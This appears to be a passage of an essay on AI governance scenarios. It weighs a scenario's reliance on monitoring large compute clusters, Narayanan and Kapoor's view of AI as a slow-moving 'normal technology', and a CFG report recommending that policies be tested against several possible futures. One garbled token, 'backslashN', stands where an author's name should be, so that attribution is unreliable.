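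The scenario is only five months old, but two of its assumptions already look doubtful. Its authors' November forecast suggests that governments may have much less time than the scenario allows. The scenario also relies on monitoring every cluster large enough for someone to misuse the published research. backslashN argues that if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumed. Meanwhile, the United States and China have agreed to set up an emergency channel.

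In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued instead that AI would change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They wanted governments to strengthen ordinary defences rather than try to restrict who can build powerful models. Models have since advanced so quickly that it is harder to rely on gradual adjustment. But the UN panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity before the Hugging Face hack, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions matter a great deal.

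*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends testing policies against several futures. Better-paid government experts and secure labs would be useful on any of these timelines, while a rule that takes four years to write would be useful only on the slower ones. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the most important American decisions will come before the next presidential election, and the people making them will have to use the powers they have now.
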